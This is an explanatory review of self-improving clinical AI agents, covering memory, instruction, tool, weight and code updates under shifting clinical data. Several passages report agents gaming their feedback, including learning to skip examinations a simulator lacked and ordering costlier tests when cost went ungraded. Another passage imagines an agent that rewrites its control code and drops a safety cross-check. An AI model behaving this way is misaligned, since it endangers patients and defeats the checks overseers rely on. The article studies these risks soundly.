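# Self-Improving AI Agents in Medicine and Shifting Clinical Data

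## What self-improving clinical agents are and how clinical data shift

A self-improving clinical agent is an AI system that does medical work in several steps and makes lasting changes to itself based on its own experience. The work might be taking a history, reading a scan or suggesting the next test. The changes might range from a new note in the agent's memory to a new version of its underlying AI model. Research papers often call such systems "self-evolving".

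Self-improving agents are appealing because clinics change. Hospitals buy new scanners, new kinds of patients arrive, and professional bodies rewrite guidelines, so a program that worked well when its developers tested it may work less well a year later. A program that learns from its own cases could in principle adapt without waiting for its developers to update it or for specialists to label every new case, which is slow and expensive. But it could also learn something false. It is hard to tell whether a program has adapted or learned something false, as much because of the clinic's data as because of the AI.

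### The agent, its model and its scaffold

An ordinary medical AI model takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns an output, such as a probability of pneumonia. An agent works in steps. It reviews the information it has, chooses an action (for example, asking the patient a question or running a tool that outlines a tumour), and uses the result to choose the next one. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of more than 300 studies of medical agents, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that an agent never observes the patient's condition directly. It has only images, earlier reports and tool outputs, so like a doctor it must keep revising its estimate of what is wrong.

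They describe the agent at any moment as a model paired with a scaffold. The model is usually a large language model that also handles images, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: the written instructions, the memory, the tools and the control code that decides which steps run and in what order. In an agent that reads CT scans, the instructions might fix the layout of the report, the memory might hold notes on earlier cases, and the control code might require every tumour measurement to be checked before a report goes out. Two hospitals could run the same model in different scaffolds and have agents that behave quite differently.

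Both an agent's scaffold and its model's weights can change. Zhu and colleagues describe scaffold changes as fast and reversible, and weight changes as a slower process of consolidation.

### Acting, receiving feedback and changing

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, give the loop a general form. The agent works on a task and leaves behind a trajectory, the full sequence of what it observed and did. It then receives feedback, which may be a score or a written comment, from the outside world or from its own checks. An update rule f turns all of this into the next version of the agent:

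next agent = f(current agent, trajectory, feedback)

The designer tries to choose the f that maximizes total performance over the whole series of tasks. In medicine each task is a patient, so an agent's early mistakes lower the total even if it later becomes excellent. A plain sum also lets many small gains outweigh one grave error, which few hospitals would accept. A designer who wants to rule that out has to do so in the measure of performance.

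Gao and colleagues count a system as self-improving only if it changes through its own experience, the change persists and alters later behaviour, and the system starts at least some of the learning itself. A chatbot that follows a correction only until the conversation closes does not qualify, because the change does not persist. Neither does a hospital model that engineers retrain every January on last year's records, because people supply the data and set the schedule. Gao and colleagues apply the definition generously, though, and include early systems in which humans still do much of the work. They describe full self-evolution without human intervention as "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

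*Asclepius* (2026) gives an example of the loop. A clinical agent works through simulated hospital shifts, following a written operating manual. Between shifts, a second agent, the proposer, reviews all the manuals tried so far, with their scores and the records of what the clinical agent did with each patient, and rewrites the best-scoring one. The proposer may edit only in response to a failure seen in at least three patients across several batches. Its edits may not include facts about particular patients, and they must change the clinical agent's behaviour, not just the manual's wording. The proposer sees six batches of simulated patients. The developers hide four more from it to test whether a new manual helps with patients who weren't used to write it.

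Here the lasting change is in a text document that a person can read. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) presents *DxEvolve*, a diagnostic agent that builds a growing store of experiences from earlier cases. On a public benchmark of de-identified patient encounters, the agent performed about as well as clinicians. Clinicians who rated the experiences blind scored later ones higher than earlier ones. The stored experience also helped with categories of disease that the initial store did not contain, and on a cohort from the Chinese PLA General Hospital, in a different health system and another language. That is decent evidence that lessons can transfer from one hospital to another, but it does not show whether they stay true as a single hospital changes.

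### The contrast with a locked algorithm

A locked algorithm stays the same between releases. Its developers train it, test it on a collection of cases and put it into use, then repeat the process if they want a better version. Its test results therefore still apply to the version in use. (A locked language model can still word its answers differently each time, since only the system producing them is fixed.) As Zhu and colleagues put it, regulators designed device approval for "a frozen artifact". A self-improving agent can change after testing, so the version that passed last month may not be the one used with patients today.

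A locked algorithm can perform worse after deployment even though its code stays the same, because conditions in the clinic can change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how clinical AI fares after development, lists factors that can alter performance: the mix of patients, how staff capture data, local information systems, workflow, clinicians' behaviour and the standard of care.

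### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a clinic's data by a joint distribution, P(X,Y). X stands for the inputs the system receives, such as an image, a set of blood results or a note. Y stands for the correct answer, for instance whether the patient has pneumonia. P(X,Y) gives how often each combination of the two occurs. It splits up in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

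P(Y|X) is the probability of disease given the inputs, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among people with or without the disease. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution P(X,Y) in the data developers used to build or test a system and the one in the data it now receives. The types of shift differ in which components of P(X,Y) change and which stay the same.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose a large retirement community opens near a hospital. The emergency department now sees many more people in their eighties, but an 83-year-old with a given set of findings is exactly as likely to have pneumonia as before. A system trained on few such patients may still do badly on them. The overall share of patients with pneumonia may also rise, because more of them belong to a high-risk group. A change in how common a disease is therefore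 does not by itself show which kind of shift has happened.

In prevalence shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, fewer of the patients who come in coughing have influenza in August than in January, but the illness looks the same in those who do. P(Y|X) also changes, since a cough and a fever point less strongly to influenza in August. This change is predictable, and someone who knows the old and new prevalence can correct for it without learning anything new about the disease.

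Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) that a change in prevalence cannot explain. Suppose a professional body lowers the systolic blood pressure threshold for hypertension from 140 to 130 mmHg. A patient with a reading of 135 who did not have hypertension last week now has it with the same reading, so every old case between the two thresholds now has the wrong label.

Real changes are seldom this pure, and changes of equipment are the messiest. A new scanner produces different pixel values from the same lungs. Zhu and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned a rule that a hazy patch on a low-dose CT at its hospital is more likely to be an artefact of how the scanner builds images than a real finding. The rule may be right for that scanner. After the hospital replaces the scanner, the haze may be disease, and an agent with the rule still in its instructions will dismiss it.

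Changes in laboratory tests can cause the same problem. If a laboratory switches to an assay that reads 20% higher on the same blood, and the agent flags any result above 50, a patient who used to measure 45 will now measure 54 and be flagged, even though nothing about the patient has changed. Changes to record templates can also cause it. If an old form left the smoking field blank when nobody had asked, and a new form fills in "never smoked" by default, "never smoked" will now include patients who were never asked, unlike in the data the agent learned from.

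The classification of these cases depends on what X means. If X is the patient's blood, the new assay changed nothing of medical interest. But the agent has only the number in the record, and if X is that number, then P(Y|X) has changed and this is concept shift. The remedy is to apply a conversion factor rather than relearn anything about the disease, but the agent may be unable to tell that from the numbers alone.

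### What a fall in prevalence does to a positive result

The effects of prevalence shift look much like those of a failing test, so a worked example is useful. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of those without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, which is the figure a doctor cares about when a patient tests positive.

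Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 1,000 patients. At 20% prevalence, 200 patients have the disease, and the test detects 180 of them. It also wrongly flags 80 of the 800 patients without the disease, so 180 of the 260 positive results, or about 69%, are correct. Prevalence then falls to 5%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
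| Correct positive results | 180 | 45 |
| False positive results | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 32% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 90% | 90% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result is nine times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (90% versus 10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. Odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, or 32%.

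The test is as good as it was, but the ratio of true to false alarms that doctors receive has fallen from more than 2:1 to less than 1:2. A manager who watches only overall accuracy sees 90% in both periods and has no reason to look further. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is also unchanged.

Suppose further that a self-improving agent tracks the share of its positive calls that pathology later confirms, and that share drops from about 70% to about 30%. Trusting a positive result less is the right response, at least while the disease stays rare. But if the agent also changes how it reads the images, as if it had been reading them badly, and becomes so strict that its sensitivity falls, it will miss patients with the disease and keep missing them when prevalence rises again.

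This assumes that the disease still looks the same in those who have it. If prevalence fell because the hospital began testing people with earlier and milder illness, sensitivity would probably fall too, and the agent really would be doing worse.

### When the clinic and the agent change together

Zhu and colleagues identify the difficulty that sets self-improving agents apart from other medical software, which is that the agent and the clinic can change at the same time. Hospitals upgrade scanners, revise protocols and serve different people, while the agent gathers experience and alters itself. The agent may therefore adapt to clinical conditions that no longer hold, and the fault is hard to diagnose because neither the clinic nor the agent offers "a stable reference frame".

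A little arithmetic shows where the trouble lies. Let S stand for the score of some version of the agent on the patients of some period. A hospital that compares autumn with spring sees one difference, which is the sum of two others:

S(autumn agent, autumn patients) − S(spring agent, spring patients)

= [S(autumn agent, autumn patients) − S(spring agent, autumn patients)]

\+ [S(spring agent, autumn patients) − S(spring agent, spring patients)]

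The upper bracket is the effect of the agent's changes to itself on its score for autumn patients. The lower bracket is the effect that the change in the clinic would have had on the agent's score if the agent had stayed the same. Both include the spring agent's score on autumn patients, which nobody observes in ordinary use because the agent has changed by autumn.

If the agent scores 86% in both seasons, it's possible that neither the agent nor the patients changed. It's also possible that the patients became harder to diagnose, which lowered the score by six points, while the agent's changes to itself raised it by six. Or the patients may have become easier to diagnose while the agent's changes lowered the score by six points. The hospital should keep the changes in the second case and undo them in the third, but its figures look the same in both.

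If the algorithm is locked, the spring and autumn versions are identical, so any difference in performance beyond chance comes from the clinic. If each version of an agent is instead tested on the same stored cases, the difference comes entirely from the agent. But this test measures how well the agent handles last spring's patients, and an agent that has correctly adapted to a new scanner might look worse on them.

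Delayed feedback adds to the confusion. Some outcomes reach an agent weeks or months after the decision, so a pathology result that arrives in November may concern a choice that the September version of the agent made about an image from the scanner in use at the time. Zhu and colleagues consider the agent's memory the most vulnerable part. Notes that an agent collected under one scanner become misleading after an upgrade, and nothing marks them as out of date unless each note is labeled with how and when the hospital acquired the underlying data.

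Zhu and colleagues propose using labels of that kind, checking the agent regularly against externally validated reference standards, and halting self-modification when incoming data differ too much from a held-out reference. Each remedy provides a fixed external point of comparison. The lack of one is therefore a hazard for an agent that relies only on its own clinic's data, and careful record-keeping can reduce that hazard. How much harm it causes in practice is harder to tell, because Zhu and colleagues argue from scenarios rather than recorded incidents, and few agents are in use that could provide such records.

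### How far practice has got

Very few clinical agents improve themselves. Zhu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, call clinical self-evolution "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability". They also find no current medical agent that runs whole clinical workflows with minimal human oversight. That kind of autonomy is different from self-improvement, since an agent could rewrite its own memory every night and still need a doctor to approve everything it does.

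Evidence about clinical agents of any kind comes mostly from outside routine care. In *Clinical AI agents*, a short review from November, Ardic (2026) found mainly technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in everyday practice. Evidence is limited even for simpler medical AI. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to the end of February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after its development and included only 18 studies or reports. Few of those observed a system in live use, and the live evidence leaned towards radiology and high-income countries. The search excluded company documents and preprints, so it surely missed some monitoring, but hospitals can learn little from monitoring that is never published.

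The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most of the agents in this research run on generative models, so they are not among the authorized devices. Patients do encounter generative AI outside that group. The glucose-sensor maker Dexcom has offered AI-generated wellness advice since 2024 in a feature that the company says needed no FDA submission. An FDA pilot programme called TEMPO lets some firms gather real-world data without prior authorization, including Limbic, whose AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

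Later news has not changed this much. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported on 18 September that the FDA had cleared software that detects and locates abnormalities on chest X-rays. The software is derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In August, the FDA (2026) had asked for public comment on how to regulate generative devices. By 3 November it had received hundreds of replies but still had only a plan to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

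Later that month, a company press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announced the designation for software that drafts radiology reports for a radiologist to edit and approve. A pilot study had found that the drafts cut reporting time by 49%. The FDA has not cleared the product, which is still for investigational use only. The designation concerns drafting, not self-improvement.

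Agent Hospital, from Tsinghua University in China, appears to be the nearest thing to a self-improving agent in live care. It began as a simulated hospital in which AI doctors practise on invented patients. In February, *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) reported that a system of that name was in extended trials at six hospitals in Beijing and two in Guangxi, and that its developers had opened it to the general public. One user, an 80-year-old woman in Beijing, types in her symptoms at home, uploads old prescriptions and test reports, and gets a preliminary assessment before her visit. However, the system doesn't seem to learn from these users. China Daily (2025) described the AI doctors as training on synthetic patients, in contrast to AI that trains on real patient data, and Wei doesn't mention the system changing itself based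 on its use by the public.

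## Choosing which parts of the agent may change

Developers who let an agent learn from its cases must decide which parts of it may change. Zhu and colleagues divide the scaffold into memory, instructions, tools and control code, and the model's weights are a fifth part. A memory update is usually the lightest change, because it adds a note and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. A change to control code is the heaviest, because it can remove a step from the agent's work.

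The risk of a change depends on whether a clinician can read it, whether anyone can undo it, how many patients it affects and what feedback prompted it. An agent can draw the wrong lesson even from a diagnosis confirmed independently of the agent, such as by a pathology result. If the feedback is a grade from another AI model, the grade itself may also be wrong.

### Memory

An agent with a memory saves information after a case and looks it up in later ones, while the model's weights stay frozen. The memory soon holds more than the model can use at once, so a retrieval step picks the few entries that best match the new patient.

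*Evo-MedAgent* (Shen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory of this kind to an agent that reads chest X-rays. The memory has three stores. The first holds past cases, each with the agent's steps, its answer, the correct answer and a guideline for next time. The second holds rules of thumb, with a running count of how often the agent was right when it used each one. The third records how reliable each of the agent's tools has been.

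After every case, the agent sees the correct answer, reviews the images and its own steps, and edits the stores. In one case, a 14-year-old had sudden chest pain, a fever and fluid around the left lung. The agent diagnosed pneumonia, but the cause was bleeding from a bony spur on a rib. It then wrote one rule not to assume pneumonia when there is fluid but no solid-looking lung above it, and another to zoom in on the ribs when fluid on one side comes with acute chest pain. In a later case, its rules about fluid helped it recognise a malignant mass that it would otherwise have called a collapsed lung.

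Shen and colleagues tested the agent on 2,500 multiple-choice questions about 675 cases from Eurorad, a database of radiology teaching cases. Compared with the same model without memory, the agent raised accuracy from 68% to an average of 79% with GPT-5-mini, and from 76% to 87% with Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the gain came from the past cases. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy was 78% with past cases alone and 71% with rules alone.

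The order of the cases affected the results. GPT-5-mini finished at 76%, 79% and 82% in three random orders. Two hospitals could install the same agent, show it the same patients in different orders and end up six points apart, which is more than half the average gain.

The gain may be smaller in a clinic. The benchmark has nearly four questions per case, so a stored answer may help if the agent later gets another question about the same patient. Teaching cases also favour unusual diseases, and a rule that warns against assuming pneumonia could do harm in an emergency department where pneumonia is far more common than rib spurs. The agent received the correct answer after every question, but feedback in real care is often delayed, partial or unreliable, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test the agent at a second hospital or on patients from a later period.

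DxEvolve, the diagnostic agent with a growing store of experiences, writes one item per patient. Each item has a pattern for finding it again, advice on which tests to order and advice on how to weigh the results. One item came from the case of a woman with right-sided abdominal pain, vomiting and chills. The agent had wrongly diagnosed a bowel obstruction because of her earlier surgery. The item includes a warning against assuming obstruction for that reason, and a note that gallstones on ultrasound, especially with local tenderness, strongly support an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor can check advice like this in about two minutes.

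The developers built the store from 2,000 patients at a Boston hospital who had acute abdominal pain and one of four diseases, and tested it on 400 others. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* reports an average accuracy gain of 9.1% over the same agent without the store. Nearly all of the gain came from the first 1,000 patients, and the next 1,000 added only 0.9%.

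At the Chinese PLA General Hospital, DxEvolve beat an earlier published system by 10.2% across 243 patients with diseases that the store covered. That system also lacked DxEvolve's step-by-step way of working through a case, so the 10.2% doesn't measure the effect of the store alone. Compared with DxEvolve without its store, the gain was 5%. For two diseases missing from the store it was 4.5%, based on just 50 patients. The lessons therefore carried over to another hospital, but with about half the benefit they had in Boston. The developers picked the 400 Boston test patients at random from the same records, so the results don't show how well the store would work for later patients.

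DxEvolve learns from strong feedback. The model that writes each item sees the diagnosis in the patient's record and the tests the treating doctors ordered. In live use, the agent would have to wait for both.

A bad memory entry affects only the patients for whom the agent retrieves it, but its error can spread to new entries. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to copy the experience they retrieve. An agent can therefore repeat an old error in a new case and then store that case as well. Selectively adding and deleting entries improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points across three agents.

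### Instructions

The model receives its instructions with every case, so a bad instruction can affect any case, with no retrieval step to limit its reach. Updating the instructions means editing text, and a second model often does the editing.

*EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes its instructions and memory after each patient, in a "Diagnose-Grade-Evolve" loop. The agent starts from a short summary, then questions a simulated patient and orders tests until it submits a diagnosis. A judge model compares that diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 0 to 100. A grader model then labels each question and test in the transcript as high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or a critical error. An editor model turns these labels into short rules for the instructions and entries for the memory. The instructions hold a fixed number of rules, and when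 they are full, the editor merges or removes the rules that the grader has cited least.

He and colleagues ran the loop on 915 cases published in ten medical journals, always in the same order. They also ran versions with parts of the loop switched off. The averages below are from runs with Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, and the cost of questions and tests is in arbitrary units.

| What changes between cases | Diagnosis score | Cost per patient |
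|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.2 | 1,380 |
| Memory only | 55.3 | 1,390 |
| Instructions only | 56.7 | 1,315 |
| Instructions and memory | 59.8 | 1,275 |
| Instructions and memory, with a grader that ignores cost | 58.6 | 1,510 |

Changing the instructions alone did slightly better than changing the memory alone, and it cost less. When the grader stopped counting cost (bottom row), the agent learned to order more expensive tests and became no more accurate. Three other underlying models gained 9 to 11 points from the full loop. Even the best average, 59.8, falls in the partly correct range of the judge's scale.

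The judge can compare the agent's diagnosis with a published one, but the labels on each step are only another model's assessment, and they can go wrong. In one example from He and colleagues, a 36-year-old woman had had bouts of dizziness and vomiting for 18 years. The agent asked for a neurological examination, and the simulator replied that none was available because the published report did not include one. The grader marked the request as inefficient, and the agent's instructions then gained a rule not to request examination items "that are not recorded".

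This rule helps save turns in the simulator. In a clinic, a neurological examination takes minutes and needs no scanner, and skipping it in a patient like this could be dangerous. A clinician would probably delete the rule, but the loop has no step for clinician review.

The simulated patient is also a weakness, because when the case report lacks the answer to a question, the patient model invents one that fits the true diagnosis, which may give the agent a hint. He and colleagues accept that their scores do not establish clinical safety, and they did not test the agent in a hospital or on data from a later period.

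Some agents keep their instructions in separate "skills", which they load only for certain kinds of case. This limits how many cases a bad instruction can affect. In a chest X-ray example from *EGSE* (2026), the agent made nine tool calls without a learned skill and wrongly diagnosed a cyst beside the heart. With the skill, it made five calls and correctly found a hernia through the diaphragm. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026) addresses the risk that learned skills could gradually loosen an agent's standards of evidence. Its framework constrains skills so that the agent does not treat a missing or inferred finding as an observed one. For instance, an agent that finds no temperature reading should not reason as if the patient had no fever.

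Developers can easily undo a change to the agent's instructions if they have kept the old text. Until they restore it, the change affects every patient who meets the rule's condition.

### Tools

A tool is a program that the agent can run, such as one that outlines a tumour or searches guidelines. Zhu and colleagues describe three ways an agent can change its tools. It can choose differently among the ones it has, adjust or repair one, or write a new one, perhaps by chaining existing tools.

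Evo-MedAgent makes only the mildest of these changes, adjusting its trust rating for each tool. It labels a tool "trusted" if the tool helped in more than 70% of at least six uses and never did direct harm. It labels a tool "avoid" if more than 60% of at least ten uses were harmful, counting each misuse as half a harmful use. It labels all other tools "caution".

A clinician can read these labels and the counts behind them, but the rule can penalize a tool for faults that have been fixed. Suppose a tool does harm in seven of its first ten uses, and its maker then fixes the fault. The agent now avoids the tool, so it collects little evidence that the tool has improved. Even with more evidence, the seven old failures would keep the tool from ever becoming "trusted". Resetting the counts with each new version of a tool would solve this. Shen and colleagues left testing the tool record for later,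 and the accuracy gains from memory came from runs without external tools.

If an agent writes a new tool, few clinicians will be able to read the code. They can still judge the tool by its results, for example by comparing its tumour measurements with a radiologist's. Such checks are needed because a wrong measurement in millimetres looks just as precise as a correct one. A bad tool is simple to remove, but until that happens it affects every case in which the agent uses it.

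### Model weights

To change the weights, developers train the model further on new examples so that its outputs move closer to the desired answers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In either case, nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading the weights.

A hospital can undo a change to the model's weights in minutes if it has kept the old weight file. But it cannot remove a single lesson this way, because restoring the file also erases everything else the model has learned since that file was saved.

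*Toward Vibe Medicine* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents VIBEMed, a system that combines changes to memory, weights and code. One agent diagnoses, another plans treatment, and a third manages what the system learns. The system is designed to update its memory after each encounter. It would also update the model's weights by training each week on 1,000 to 3,000 successful cases and each month on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs of successful and failed cases.

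VIBEMed counts a case as a success if clinicians adopted more than 80% of its recommendations and the patient did well, and as a failure if they rejected more than half or the system detected an adverse event. This feedback includes real clinical judgement, but it is not the same as a confirmed diagnosis, and the system can learn a mistaken habit that a hospital's doctors share. Whether new weights are put into use depends on automatic measures and another model's grading.

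Zhang, Ren and colleagues tested only a small part of their design. They gave a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, one round of training on about 4,000 medical treatment examples and 10,000 general ones. They compared it with the original on seven sets of medical tasks, using three other models as graders. Five scores rose. Long-term health management improved most, from 30.8 to 43.2, and treatment planning rose from 21.6 to 25.5. The other two scores fell, diagnosis from 26.7 to 24.7 and risk assessment from 38.8 to 35.8.

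The average of the seven scores rose from 24.0 to 26.3, so a developer who looked only at the average would have approved a model that had become worse at diagnosis. The test is small, but it shows that a weight update can change how a model diagnoses even when nobody intended it to.

A separate test used 30 synthetic cases, each with a planted error. The diagnosing and treatment agents together scored 39.2 out of 40, against 35.1 for a plain model. One AI model wrote the cases and another graded the answers, and no learning took place during the test. Zhang, Ren and colleagues did not test the system in live care or on data from a later period, and they say they have not evaluated the three levels of change separately or tested the safety mechanisms.

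A further risk, according to Zhu and colleagues, is that each round of training on the agent's own outputs pulls the model towards the common findings it reports with confidence, until rare diseases drop out of its answers. Average accuracy would barely fall. If a disease affects one patient in 500, missing every case lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Control code

Zhu and colleagues imagine a pathology agent that rewrites its own control code to work faster and accidentally drops a step that cross-checks its findings. Its reports still look complete, so a doctor who might notice a wrong sentence can't tell from the report that the check is missing. Most clinicians also can't read the code change, as a programmer could. Restoring the old version is easy once somebody has noticed the fault.

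In VIBEMed's design, a change to the code can begin when a user asks for something the system cannot do. A model writes a specification, the code and a set of tests. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted permissions, and the model revises it until it passes the tests. The user then gets a report on which data the new function will use and what might go wrong, and must approve the function before it goes live.

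These precautions are sensible, but a sandbox mainly protects the hospital's computers. It doesn't protect a patient from code that runs without errors but calculates the wrong drug dose. Tests might catch the mistake, but the same model may write both the code and the tests, and it can easily repeat a misunderstanding in both. Zhu and colleagues recommend a fixed set of tests that the agent cannot alter, along with strict rules, for example that no finding may disappear from a report without an explicit justification.

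Medical research on agents that rewrite their own code appears to have barely begun. Most examples come from general AI research. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps a rewrite only if it does better on a benchmark.

### Is readable memory safer than a weight update?

Many developers of medical agents prefer memory to weight updates because they consider it safer. Clinicians can inspect, correct or withdraw the items in DxEvolve's memory without retraining anything. If an agent has noted that haze on a hospital's low-dose CTs is usually an artefact, someone can delete the note as soon as the hospital replaces the scanner, without affecting the other lessons. They could not find and delete the same lesson if it were stored in the weights.

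This is a good argument as long as somebody reads the entries. Two doctors rated 40 of DxEvolve's entries highly, with averages of 4.17 out of 5 for early entries and 4.47 for late ones. But those 40 are only 2% of a store built from 2,000 patients. Reading the whole store at two minutes per entry would take about 67 hours, and a busy department would soon add more entries.

Reading every entry in the agent's memory would not show how the agent will behave, because an entry matters only when the agent retrieves it, and its effect depends on which other entries are retrieved with it. In *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with travel-planning tasks. They kept each question and its right answer fixed and added as many as eight other memories, of which the agent could retrieve only three at a time. Unrelated memories did fairly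 little harm, but repeats of an old preference, or entries that conflicted with the new one, often stopped the agent from adopting a valid update.

A medical agent might have a dozen notes that treat a systolic blood pressure of 135 as normal and one that gives the new threshold of 130. All thirteen are readable, and each was correct when the agent wrote it, but a search that returns three notes may return only old ones. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that out-of-date experience loses much of its benefit in whatever form an agent keeps it.

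The most worrying evidence is that agents can get worse when they keep rewriting their lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 abstract visual puzzles that it could already solve every time. The model saw the correct solutions and revised its written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles using those lessons. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved them all. Both methods used the same puzzles and solutions, so the repeated rewriting caused the decline.

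Zhang, Lin and colleagues trace the failures to several errors. The model groups different kinds of problems together, fits its lessons too closely to a narrow run of examples, and drops the conditions under which a lesson holds. Dropping conditions seems especially dangerous in medicine, where one careless edit could turn "haze on this scanner's low-dose images is often an artefact" into "haze is often an artefact".

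Stronger models have the same problem. When agents had full control of their own memories, all four models in the test improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of puzzles without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and had dropped to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above where it started. Keeping the original records worked about as well as most of the methods that condensed them into lessons.

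This pattern was found with puzzles rather than patients, but Evo-MedAgent's results fit it, since its past cases helped far more than its rules. The finding also suggests that some of the medical agents are more likely than others to garble what they have learned. EvoClinician merges rules whenever its instructions fill up, so it has more opportunities to garble them than DxEvolve, which writes each item once and doesn't change it.

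Despite other evidence against large memories, *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better on average as their pool of memories grew, so size alone is probably not what ruins a memory. There is no simple way to tell when a memory is going bad. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) found that the similarity of the entries to one another is not a reliable sign.

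Deleting a bad note also has limits, because any general rule the agent has already drawn from it remains. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists compression, interference and revision of memory among the ways such agents get worse over time, so frozen weights offer less reassurance than they appear to.

Readable memory is easier to correct than weights once somebody has found the fault, but there is little reason to think it goes wrong less often. None of the four medical systems compares the two directly. A direct comparison would need two copies of one agent, one learning through memory and the other through its weights, with the same patients and feedback. *MedEvoEval* (2026) provides part of the method by comparing simulated doctors with no memory, a new memory and a mature one.

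Such a comparison should also count the correct diagnoses that a change makes wrong, as *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) recommends. If adding a memory corrects 12 diagnoses in 100 but makes 5 others wrong, accuracy rises by seven points, but a hospital would still want to know which five patients were newly misdiagnosed.

For now, the most defensible starting point is a store of unaltered past cases with confirmed diagnoses, and instructions that change only after a clinician has read the new wording. Changes to weights and control code need much more testing because a clinician can learn little from reading them. In the table, a locked test set is a set of cases that is fixed in advance and that the agent never learns from.

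| Part | Can a clinician read it? | Can it be undone? | Evidence needed before relying on a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Yes, entry by entry, but not the combined effect of thousands | Yes, one entry at a time, though rules drawn from an entry may remain | A confirmed diagnosis behind each entry, and regular tests of the whole store against no memory on a locked test set |
| Instructions | Yes, if they stay short | Yes, by restoring the old text | A clinician's review of the wording, and a locked test set that includes patients the new rule was not written for |
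| Tools | Trust labels, yes; code, seldom | Yes, by restoring the old tool or label | Comparison of the tool's results with reference measurements, then a test of the agent using it |
| Model weights | No | Only as a whole, with the loss of later lessons | A full retest on every task, with separate results for rare diseases and for each scanner |
| Control code | Seldom; a programmer can | Yes, once somebody notices the fault | A full retest, fixed tests that the agent cannot alter, and proof that no finding or safety check has disappeared |

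## Training the agent in simulated clinics

A clinical gym is a simulated clinical setting in which an agent acts, receives an automatic score and learns from it. This lets the agent learn by trial and error without harming patients. Hospitals can also use gyms to train models that they run themselves. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) explains that privacy rules often lead hospitals to run openly available models on their own computers, and that these models usually handle health records worse than commercial ones until they are trained for the job.

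The drawback is that the agent learns whatever raises its score, which may or may not be good medicine.

### One episode from start to finish

In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in a copy of a hospital record system that holds the records of about 100 real, anonymized patients. In one type of task, the agent is told to check a patient's potassium and order a replacement dose if the level is below 3.5. It queries the record system, gets a value of 2.8, places an order and ends the episode. A verifier, here a program with 1,340 lines of rules, checks the order against the hospital protocol.

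The agent earns 1.0 if the verifier passes its work, plus a little partial credit for an order of the right type and structure. It loses 0.15 for an order that the patient didn't need and 0.20 for finishing without using any tool. The partial credit gives an agent that got only the dose wrong a higher score than one that placed a nonsensical order. The penalty for needless orders keeps the agent from learning to order something for every patient.

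Reinforcement learning then uses the score to adjust the model's weights, making choices that led to high scores more likely. The agent attempts each task four times. Suppose its attempts score 1.25, 0.25, 0.10 and −0.20, for an average of 0.35. Training makes the choices in the best attempt more likely, because it scored 0.90 above the average, and the choices in the other three less likely, because they scored below it. This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and several of the gyms below use it.

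If all four attempts at a task score the same, the agent learns nothing from them, which happened with about one group in five. The untrained model never succeeded at 10 of the 19 task types in the test, and reinforcement learning barely changed that. Some orders need an exact product code, which an agent won't find by guessing. On 107 tasks that Mantravadi and colleagues kept out of training, reinforcement learning raised the success rate only from 16.6% to 18.2%, while a copy of the model trained to imitate correct worked examples reached 34.1%. Trial and error seems best suited to decisions the agent already gets right some of the time.

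### Record databases, simulated patients and hospital software

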